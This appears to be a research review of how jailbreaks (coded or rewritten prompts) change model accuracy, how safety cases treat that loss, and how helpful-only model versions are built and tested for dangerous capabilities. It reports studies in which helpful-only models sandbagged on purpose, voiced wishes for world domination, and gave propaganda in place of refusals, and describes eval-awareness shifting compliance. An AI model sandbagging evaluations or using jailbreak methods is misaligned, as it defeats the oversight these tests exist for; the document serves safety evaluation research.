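| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The last column averages the losses on the five tests, so it differs slightly from what the first two columns would give.

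The table understates the gap between weak and strong models' losses, because even a model that guesses gets some questions right. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets 25%, Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, losing 39% of its accuracy but 64% of its lead over guessing. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 6% of its accuracy and 8% of its lead.

More thinking reduced the loss on four of the five tests. On those four, the average loss for Opus 4.6 fell from 9.9% to 3.5%. On the fifth, CloningScenarios, which is about planning DNA experiments, the loss rose from 17% to 25%, because thinking raised accuracy from 75.8% to 97.0% without a jailbreak but only from 62.7% to 73.2% with one. The scores on this test are all multiples of 1/33, so it evidently has 33 questions, and the increase without a jailbreak amounts to only seven more correct answers.

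### Codes and other disguises

The average combines jailbreaks with very different effects. Those that leave the question readable lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but typically lowered every later model's by less than 10%. Jailbreaks that put the question in code caused larger losses, which shrank more gradually in later models. The stronger models read simple, well-known codes almost as easily as plain English, but a few elaborate codes still lowered every model's accuracy.

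Much of the accuracy loss seems to depend on whether the model can decode the question. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA transcripts from three models and found that decoding success correlated strongly with task success (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read four codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also lowered accuracy more, both among the codes and among the other attacks.

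The average loss of accuracy across all 28 jailbreaks is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker would lose. Most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's safety classifiers, and an attacker would choose the least damaging one that still works. The strongest known attack caused almost no loss of accuracy on these tests.

### Questions that need reasoning

To estimate how much reasoning each test requires, the researchers compared each model's best score with its score when it had to answer immediately, both without a jailbreak. The table shows the difference next to the accuracy lost under jailbreaks.

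| Test | Gain from reasoning | Average loss, all models | Loss, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biosecurity knowledge) | 1 point | 12% | 2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 7 points | 12% | 0% |
| VCT (virology, text questions only) | 7 points | 19% | 6% |
| CloningScenarios | 17 points | 25% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 25 points | 22% | 6% |

Jailbreaks generally lower accuracy more on tests that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern only suggestive, because it rests on five tests that also differ in other ways. They suggest, but did not test, that decoding competes with reasoning for the model's capacity and that small errors then build up from step to step.

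Length is the most troublesome of those other differences. CloningScenarios has long questions, and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, compared with about 2,200 or fewer on every other test. The large loss of accuracy that remains on CloningScenarios may come from decoding a very long text rather than from the reasoning afterward. At maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost no more on GPQA than on the virology questions, although GPQA needs far more reasoning. A fairer test would vary the amount of reasoning while keeping question length constant.

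### Agents with jailbroken instructions

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the first large comparison of jailbroken and ordinary agents, found little loss of accuracy from jailbreaking. It used 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, each with a harmless counterpart. Every task required two to eight simulated tools. Scoring relied mostly on fixed checks, such as whether the agent had emailed the right address, and used a language model only for narrow judgments.

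Under a jailbreak template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks it did not refuse and 82% on the harmless versions. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%, a loss of about 6%. But Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively easy, and this comparison used one template, which left the request readable. The harmless tasks also differed from the malicious ones, so a small difference in difficulty could have hidden a loss or made one appear.

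The 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues found a very different result on a harder test, which gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 open-ended biology tasks that required searching, delegating work to other agents and writing up an answer. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, with individual losses from 2% to 76%.

Some of this loss comes from requiring the agents to work in code. The researchers told them to do so throughout, because a monitor could easily catch an agent that decoded its instructions and then worked in plain English. The agents used the code in only 28% to 77% of their turns, depending on the code. The 40% figure therefore describes agents that were struggling with an unusual extra burden and would often have been caught anyway. But the jailbreaks that used no code also caused losses of more than 10%,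 so this burden can't explain all of the loss.

Zhu and colleagues call the agent test preliminary. It had 30 tasks for each jailbreak, and a more skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks in ways that reduce performance less. Together, the test and *AgentHarm* suggest that an agent can do short, simple tasks about as well with a readable jailbreak as without one, but may still do much worse on long tasks.

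### Why the Llama models showed no such trend

The 2025 and 2026 experiments differ in at least six ways, any of which could affect how the loss changes with capability.

| | Llama experiments, 2025 | Claude experiments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | Five Claude models |
| Reason to refuse | An instruction forbade the subject | None, since the questions were harmless |
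| Tasks | Biosecurity questions and school maths | Five sets of science questions |
| Attacks | Eight, some using another model to rewrite the prompt | 28 fixed templates |
| Answers counted | Only those the attack obtained | All questions |
| Ways of asking | One prescribed format | Best of ten |

The results most likely differ because the studies used different attacks. Nikolić and colleagues found the largest losses on maths with attacks that rewrite the prompt, which can drop details that even a very capable model can't recover. Attacks that put the question in code keep all its information, so a model that reads the code well can recover the question. The 2026 collection includes no attack that needs another model to rewrite the question, so it doesn't measure the effect of losing details this way.

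This would also explain why only the 2026 study found greater losses on reasoning-heavy tests. Rewriting can damage easy and hard questions alike, but a model that has to decode a question and then reason about it can make mistakes at either step.

The two sets of models also barely overlap in ability. On biosecurity questions from WMDP, the Llama models scored between 69.5% and 82.8% without a jailbreak, and the Claude models between 82.2% and 89.9%, so the weakest Claude model scored about the same as the largest Llama model. Both findings could be correct if the accuracy loss from jailbreaks stays high up to roughly that level and falls above it. However, one knowledge test is a crude measure of ability, and Haiku 4.5 may be well ahead of Llama on other tasks.

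The scoring rules could also produce part of the difference. If a weak model could not read a coded question and gave no usable answer, the 2025 rule would count that as a failed attack and exclude it from the accuracy figure, while the 2026 rule would count it as a wrong answer. Some of Haiku 4.5's large loss may therefore come from failures that the earlier study would have excluded. Asking in ten ways may also favor the stronger models, because they gained more from elaborate instructions, while the weakest most often did best when asked for the answer directly.

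The choice of tasks explains less of the difference between the studies, because even on the biosecurity questions that both used, the average accuracy loss for Claude fell from 33% to 2%.

The effect of the refusals' source is harder to judge. Claude had no refusal to overcome, so the 2026 losses come from the changes to the prompt alone, whereas the Llama models were given both an instruction to refuse and a jailbreak that contradicted it. Nikolić and colleagues found losses with all three of their methods for making models refuse, but they compared the three model sizes only with the instruction.

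Researchers have directly tested only the effect of thinking effort, and only on one model. Running the 2026 attacks on the three Llama models, and the rewriting attacks on recent Claude models, would separate the effect of the attacks from that of the models. Scoring all of these runs under both rules would show how much the choice of rule affects the results.

### One developer and one kind of question

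Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other developers' models but tested only Anthropic's. Among these models, capability varies along with size, age and training. The newer ones may simply have seen more coded text and so have become better at reading codes, without gaining any general resistance to jailbreaks. The study stops at Opus 4.6, so it does not cover Fable 5 or Mythos 5. No independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026.

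The multiple-choice format probably makes the losses look smaller. In the two-step versions of the test, the model received the answer options in plain English even when the question was encoded. A model that understood only part of the question could use the options to work out the rest, but it would not have this help when a user asks for instructions, because such a request has no answer options.

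Testing on harmless questions also misses any loss that depends on how the model classifies the request, such as the deliberate errors that Panfilov and colleagues studied. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the losses carry over to harmful requests.

### Counting the loss as protection

How much accuracy a jailbreak costs matters to developers because they have to argue that a dangerous model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a set level. The argument for including the lost accuracy in one runs as follows:

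1. A jailbroken model's answers are less accurate than the answers the same model would give without restrictions.
2. Less accurate answers give an attacker less help.
3. An attacker who jailbreaks the model therefore gets only part of the help it could give.
4. A developer may therefore count the missing part as protection.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which explains the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, states that jailbreaks that substantially reduce a model's capabilities are "unlikely to uplift a threat actor". The company used this reasoning to decide which jailbreaks to worry about most, but did not quantify how much protection the reduced capabilities provide. In a related report on its safeguards, Anthropic says the most concerning jailbreaks are those that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a subject. The 2026 results are compatible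 with both statements, and suggest that as models improve, fewer jailbreaks will reduce capabilities enough to be harmless.

A safety case can include the loss without assuming it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, have expert testers try to get harmful requests past a model's safeguards. Graders then score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unrestricted model would give. The developer uses the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. If an attacker makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

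P(success after r/Q + E(r) days, with safeguards) = P(success after r/Q days, without safeguards)

Suppose a project needs 60 requests at two a day. Without safeguards, that takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 50 days as an unrestricted user has after 30. Worse answers would lengthen the project further. If grades add up and each jailbroken answer earns 0.8 where an unrestricted one earns 1, the attacker needs 75 answers to get the value of 60 unrestricted ones.

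For their worst case, Clymer and colleagues assume that jailbreaking causes no loss of accuracy. They simulate the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that works on every request, and assume that the model then behaves as if it had no safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. The protection in that case comes from the speed of the response, so it would not depend on jailbreaks lowering accuracy.

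Zhu and colleagues reject the fourth step. They argue that the accuracy loss from a given jailbreak shrinks as the target model improves, and that the best attacks already avoid it. They recommend that risk assessments assume no loss unless somebody has tested the particular combination of model, jailbreak and task. Grading real attacks, as in the example safety case, would meet that condition, but only until attackers find a better jailbreak.

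Their accuracy figures support a further objection, which applies even where jailbreaks still lower accuracy. A jailbroken model's danger depends on what it can still do, not on the share of its ability it has lost. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking still beat an unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. If it had lost a third of its accuracy, as Haiku 4.5 did, it would still have scored about 56%, compared with 41% for Haiku 4.5 under the same attacks.

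The second step also needs more support than it usually gets. An attacker can recover some of the lost accuracy by asking the same question several times, comparing the answers and checking them against other sources. On a long project, however, the loss may compound, so that a 7.7% loss at each of ten stages would become a 55% loss overall. Long tasks matter most to the safety case because Anthropic describes the weapons projects it worries about as slow, prone to failure and dependent on repeated use of the model. Among these studies, only the preliminary agent test provides evidence on such tasks.

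## Helpful-only models in tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers often use helpful-only versions of their models in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Testing a helpful-only version lets a developer measure what the model can do when nothing makes it refuse, without having to search for the best jailbreak.

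### How refusals can hide a dangerous ability

Most of Anthropic's tests for catastrophic risk are "rule-out" evaluations, according to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. If a model scores below a set threshold, the company concludes that the model doesn't yet have the dangerous ability. A score above the threshold means only that this test can no longer rule the ability out.

Counting refusals as wrong answers makes a model look less useful on an ordinary benchmark, but safer in a rule-out evaluation. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a model could answer 80% of the questions correctly but refuses 60% of them. If the refused questions are as easy as the rest, it scores 0.4 × 80% = 32%, and the developer wrongly concludes that the model lacks the ability. Dropping the refused questions doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the model probably refuses the most dangerous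 questions, which matter most.

The hidden ability matters partly because people can get past the refusals, and Bowen and colleagues list several ways to do so. People can use jailbreaks, retrain a model whose weights are public, or retrain some closed models through a company's fine-tuning service, whose filters researchers have repeatedly bypassed. Thieves or disloyal employees could also steal the weights.

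### The case for testing both versions

Bowen and colleagues, who work at the research organization FAR.AI, proposed in March 2025 that developers report safety tests of each model both before and after mitigations, meaning refusal training and filters. The first test estimates how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the second measures how well the safeguards work. What a developer should do next depends on both results:

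| | The released version reliably refuses dangerous requests | The released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests find no dangerous ability** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but later models will need better safeguards |
| **Tests find a dangerous ability** | May be safe behind an API, if the developer protects the weights and restricts fine-tuning | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

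They illustrated the scheme with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without refusals, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions in WMDP, which the released models almost never refuse. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o turn the questions into open-ended requests closer to what an attacker might ask, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

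| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, were about equally accurate. If accuracy above 60% is unacceptable, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, but OpenAI could have offered o1 through an API and concentrated on protecting o1's weights. If accuracy up to 80% is acceptable, all four models were safe enough to release.

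Bowen and colleagues present these thresholds as illustrations, and nobody has established what score on a chemistry quiz makes a model dangerous. The compliance figures are rough, since 10–15% of 39 requests is only about four to six answers. The figures still show that ability and compliance can vary independently, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers need to test both a model's dangerous abilities and its refusals so that they can plan, even if one sound argument for safety would be enough. That argument could be either that the helpful-only version can't do anything dangerous or that the released version always refuses dangerous requests. Developers test ability to learn what harm the model could do if its safeguards fail, and they test refusals on a harmless model to learn whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one.

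The first half of this reply is stronger, because a reliable refusal rate can become useless as soon as somebody finds a new jailbreak. The second half assumes that the next model will refuse much as the current one does. In the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues, refusals changed considerably between Claude releases, so a good result on one model may be a poor guide to how its successor will behave.

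Another objection is that a helpful-only version is a more attractive target for thieves than the released model. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend strict limits on access. They also acknowledge that their proposal mainly concerns misuse by people and doesn't address models that might deceive their developers.

### What developers had published by early 2025

Bowen and colleagues also reviewed what developers had published about their models, and found that few had reported results for both versions.

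| Developer and model | What its reports contained |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Scores before and after mitigations, with descriptions of the tests |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed certain thresholds, but no results for the released version |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Results for the released version, with a remark that it refused more often than earlier models |
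| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence reporting no meaningful help to malicious actors, without naming the version tested |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | A brief test of the released version on requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | No safety evaluation |

Google's omission mattered because Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 at the time without restricting the training data. Its test results therefore reflected safeguards that customers could easily remove. Outside evaluators such as METR and the British government's AI Safety Institute couldn't make up for the omission, because they also worked mostly with released versions through APIs.

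The labels also didn't make clear how often the models still refused. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. Anthropic didn't define "low-refusal" or report how often its low-refusal models refused. If such a model still refuses a fifth of the questions, those refusals make its score too low, though by less than the released model's.

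Laws did little to require test results for models both with and without mitigations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would not have explicitly required both. The second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice asked AI developers to compare a model's risk with and without mitigations, but later drafts could have dropped this.

### Anthropic's tests in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 system cards give more detail on its use of helpful-only versions. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested the final release candidate, several helpful-only snapshots (copies of the model saved during training) and several snapshots with harmlessness training. Some did better on biology tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. For its automated tests of biological risk, Anthropic ran several snapshots of both kinds and reported the highest score on each test.

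Reporting the highest score is cautious, but chance inflates that score. If five snapshots would each score 60% on average and each result has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the five will average about 63.5%. In a safety test, overestimating a capability is preferable to underestimating it.

Trials with human participants take longer, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It compared automated test scores to confirm that this snapshot's dangerous abilities were similar to the released model's. In one trial, participants with the model did about twice as well on a creative biology task as those without it, although experts didn't broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Because the participants used a helpful-only version, the result estimates how much the model would help someone who had already got past its refusals.

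Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 follows the same practice with fewer tests. The model scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. Each score is the highest from any snapshot, and Anthropic doesn't report in the card whether it came from a helpful-only version. This doesn't affect a rule-out decision, but it means readers can't work out how much refusals lowered the released model's score.

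The closest thing to a paired result is a test of influence campaigns. Anthropic instructed each model to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, either to discourage people from voting for a candidate or to inflame social divisions. The model had to adapt as the platforms banned accounts and limited posting. The table gives each model's median score, out of 32, from eight attempts at the hardest level.

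| Model | Helpful-only, voter suppression | Helpful-only, social division | Fully trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 | Refused |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 | Refused |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 | Refused |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 | Refused |

Testing only the fully trained versions would have shown no difference between the four models. Opus 5.5 was released in September, and Anthropic reports that a helpful-only version of it did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

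Anthropic also publishes refusal rates, which Bowen and colleagues had found missing for its earlier models. Opus 5 refused 89% of malicious requests in a coding test and 94% of malicious tasks on a simulated computer. But Anthropic mostly reports ability and refusals on different tasks, so readers can't, for example, compare the two versions' biology scores to see how much protection the safeguards add.

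The difference between a model with safeguards and the same model without them may be large. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it put the model below its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Fable 5 has the same weights, so anyone who got past all of its safeguards would have the same ability available.

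### How developers make a helpful-only version

A developer can make a helpful-only model by post-training a separate branch without harmlessness training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, or by removing refusals from a model that already has them. Anthropic's descriptions of its helpful-only models don't make clear which method it uses. In different places, the Opus 5 card describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, having its harmlessness safeguards removed, and having "reduced harmlessness training", which could still leave some refusals.

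A helpful-only model trained as a separate branch avoids damage from refusal removal. But developers put most of their effort into the version they sell, and a branch that misses the last rounds of training may be worse at using tools or finishing long tasks. Removing refusals from the finished model keeps that training but may damage the model's reasoning, as happened with several open models after retraining or abliteration.

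Either route can leave refusals behind. If A is the model's true accuracy, k the share of that accuracy the helpful-only version keeps and r the share of questions it still refuses, its measured score is

score = (1 − r) × k × A

With a true accuracy of 80%, a 5% relative loss of accuracy and a refusal rate of 10%, the score is 0.9 × 0.95 × 80% = 68.4%. A developer with a threshold of 70% would conclude that the model is safe, although its true accuracy is ten points above the threshold.

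Both errors lower the score and are fairly easy to check for. The developer can count refusals on the test itself and run both versions on harmless tasks, where Bowen and colleagues expect a proper pre-mitigation version to do at least as well as the released one.

Anthropic ran one such check on Opus 4.6. According to the company's description, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it randomly drew 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, and unusually unhelpful answers. However, as with jailbroken answers, a grader needs knowledge of the subject to recognize deliberate errors.

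### Unexpected behavior after helpful-only training

Training a model to comply with harmful requests can also change how it behaves in other situations. In 2026, researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two AI safety research programs, tested five models without the usual refusals. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Zhao and Dong's Jinx version of Qwen3-32B and an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-35B.

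The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 did so to some extent. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 frequently expressed regret when the user asked about a harmful answer they had given. Most models agreed with users who described delusions, and most still helped with harmful requests when instructed in the system prompt to refuse. Developers therefore can't use those models to test safeguards that rely on such a prompt.

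Some models also showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of behavior makes a model act badly in unrelated situations. Jinx's responses encouraged users to take dangerous or criminal actions and sometimes expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave such responses much less often, and usually just expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help people better.

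The most worrying result for capability testing is that the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged, or did badly on purpose, much more often than the ordinary version. The researchers gave the models simple arithmetic problems, a goal to pursue and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The ordinary version often recognized the situation as a test and ignored the setup. The result shows that a helpful-only model won't always perform as well as it can, but it doesn't show that published scores are too low, because most dangerous-capability tests don't give a model a reason to do badly.

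They also asked about subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, which Qwen models learn to avoid. They counted an answer as censored if the model refused or gave the government's view. These are the results when the models could reason before answering:

| Model | Censored answers | Government's view | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-35B | 93.5% | 72.5% | 21.0% |
| Abliterated Qwen3.5-35B | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0% |
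| Jinx (Qwen3-32B) | 55.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abliteration removed every refusal from Qwen3.5, but the model gave the government's view instead. Someone who counted only refusals would conclude that the edit had worked perfectly. A dangerous-capability test could be misread in the same way if the model has learned both to refuse and to give misleading answers on a subject.

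To test whether helpful-only training causes these problems, the researchers trained three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used supervised examples of compliance with harmful requests, then reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, along with maths problems to preserve general ability. The trained models had many of the same faults. Copies given the same amount of harmless data in the supervised stage still refused harmful requests and showed no serious misalignment, so the faults probably came from the content of the training.

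Some pretrained models that had no harmlessness training, and learned to follow instructions only from harmless maths conversations, still often refused harmful requests, presumably because their pretraining text contained refusals or moral objections. Training these models to comply often produced more emergent misalignment than training finished assistants to comply. Developers therefore can't assume that a model without harmlessness training will answer everything.

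The problems shrank when the researchers also taught the models a consistent character. They wrote a document describing how a helpful-only assistant should think and behave and trained the models on questions about it. For some models, they added synthetic documents based on the same description. These models still complied with harmful requests, but they showed less misalignment, expressed less regret and were better at following a system prompt that told them to refuse. But they often still validated delusions, and those trained on the synthetic documents sandbagged more than the other versions, occasionally without an assigned goal.

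Faults in helpful-only models can affect other safety tests. When it tested Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a helpful-only Opus 4.5 to conduct and score about 2,400 simulated conversations with each model it compared. A model in this role must be willing to write harmful messages when it plays a malicious user, but it could distort the scores if it agrees too readily or sometimes refuses.

### When a model thinks it is taking a test

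A developer might not need to build a helpful-only version if the released model would answer dangerous questions whenever it thought they were a test of its ability. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied how a model's beliefs about being tested relate to its compliance. They collected 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests that often made it suspect a test, and had another model classify its written reasoning.

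| What the model wrote about being tested | Share of all answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its ability | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of some unspecified kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Zhuang and Aranguri averaged the results by prompt and found that the model complied 57% of the time when it mentioned a test of ability and 25% when it mentioned a test of safety. The gap ranged from 24 to 46 points when they altered the model's activations to make it more or less aware of being tested. But the model refused least often when it didn't mention a test at all, so the belief that its ability is being tested doesn't remove refusals.

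The model formed these beliefs in its own reasoning, and nobody told it that it was taking a capability test. If the prompt said so, the model might treat the statement as an attempt to manipulate it. The prompts also came from one dataset, and the researchers chose them because they provoked suspicion.

To test for causation, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted a sentence about being tested into reasoning that had not mentioned it. They report that ten of 11 sentences changed compliance in the predicted direction, but the paper is inconsistent about which direction that was. In the results section, sentences about ability lowered compliance and sentences about safety raised it, while the discussion reports the opposite. The discussion matches the table above, so compliance and refusal may be swapped in the results section. Until someone resolves this, the correlation is better established than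 the causal effect.

Even on the more favorable reading, about four in ten answers would still be refusals. The finding matters more for testing the released version, because its measured refusal rate may depend on how the model classifies the test.

### Whether the score is an upper bound

Anthropic describes the highest score across its snapshots as an estimate of the model's "capabilities ceiling". This score is probably higher than an ordinary user of the public product could obtain. That user has to get past the refusals and classifiers, and a jailbreak may make the answers less accurate. The user may also lack the skill to use the model well. The Opus 5 card notes that Anthropic designs its automated tests to bring out as much ability as possible, while even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most scientific help from a model.

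An experiment in the same card illustrates the gap between test scores and useful work. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests. Anthropic then asked both to plan a 24-hour protein-design project and deliver 30 designs for a protein that binds to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to measure the difference between the models reliably.

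A skilled and patient group could get better results from a model than its evaluators did. Bowen and colleagues point out that better prompts or tools may bring out abilities that the evaluators missed, and recommend treating results as lower bounds with a safety margin. Someone who has the weights can keep trying for years, longer than evaluators have before a release.

Repeated attempts also help. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

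1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This helps someone misusing the model only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy for a computer attack that either works or fails, but hard for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to test.

Someone with a model's weights can also train it for a harmful task, which may add ability as well as remove refusals. To study this possibility before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology tasks, with web browsing, and at hacking challenges. The trained versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. They were at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's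 decision to release gpt-oss.

This worst-case training tests open-weight models better than an ordinary helpful-only version does, because it includes capabilities an attacker could add. It can still underestimate what an attacker could achieve, since another group might have better data or spend more on training. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with the models available in 2025, but the weights will remain public as tools and training methods improve.

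A helpful-only model's score is a reasonable upper estimate of what an unskilled person could get from a protected product, provided that the helpful-only model rarely refuses and its capabilities have suffered little damage. A well-funded group that has the weights could exceed that estimate.

### What outside evaluators need to check a score

Bowen and colleagues want developers to give government safety agencies access to versions of their models without mitigations. They cite Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets authorities evaluate general-purpose models through APIs or other technical means, including access to source code. Developers would share detailed results confidentially when publishing them would be dangerous, and the agency would write a public summary.

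Access to the helpful-only version alone would not be enough, because an outsider also has to find out whether it represents the released model's ability. Each possible error requires different evidence:

| Possible error | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| The helpful-only version still refuses | Its answers to every question in the test |
| Removing refusals damaged it, or it missed later training | Both versions, to compare on harmless tasks of similar difficulty |
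| It gives wrong answers on purpose | Full transcripts with reasoning, and experts who can check the answers |
| The highest score came from a lucky run | Separate scores for each snapshot and repeated runs |
| The developer did too little to bring out its ability | The prompts, tools and time limits, and permission to try others |
| Further training could add dangerous abilities | Permission to fine-tune the model |

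An evaluator can do most of this through a private API without holding the weights, which limits the risk of theft. Some kinds of fine-tuning would require deeper access, as would checking the model's activations for signs of deliberate errors. The developer could run that work on its own computers under the evaluator's direction, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer to use the right model.
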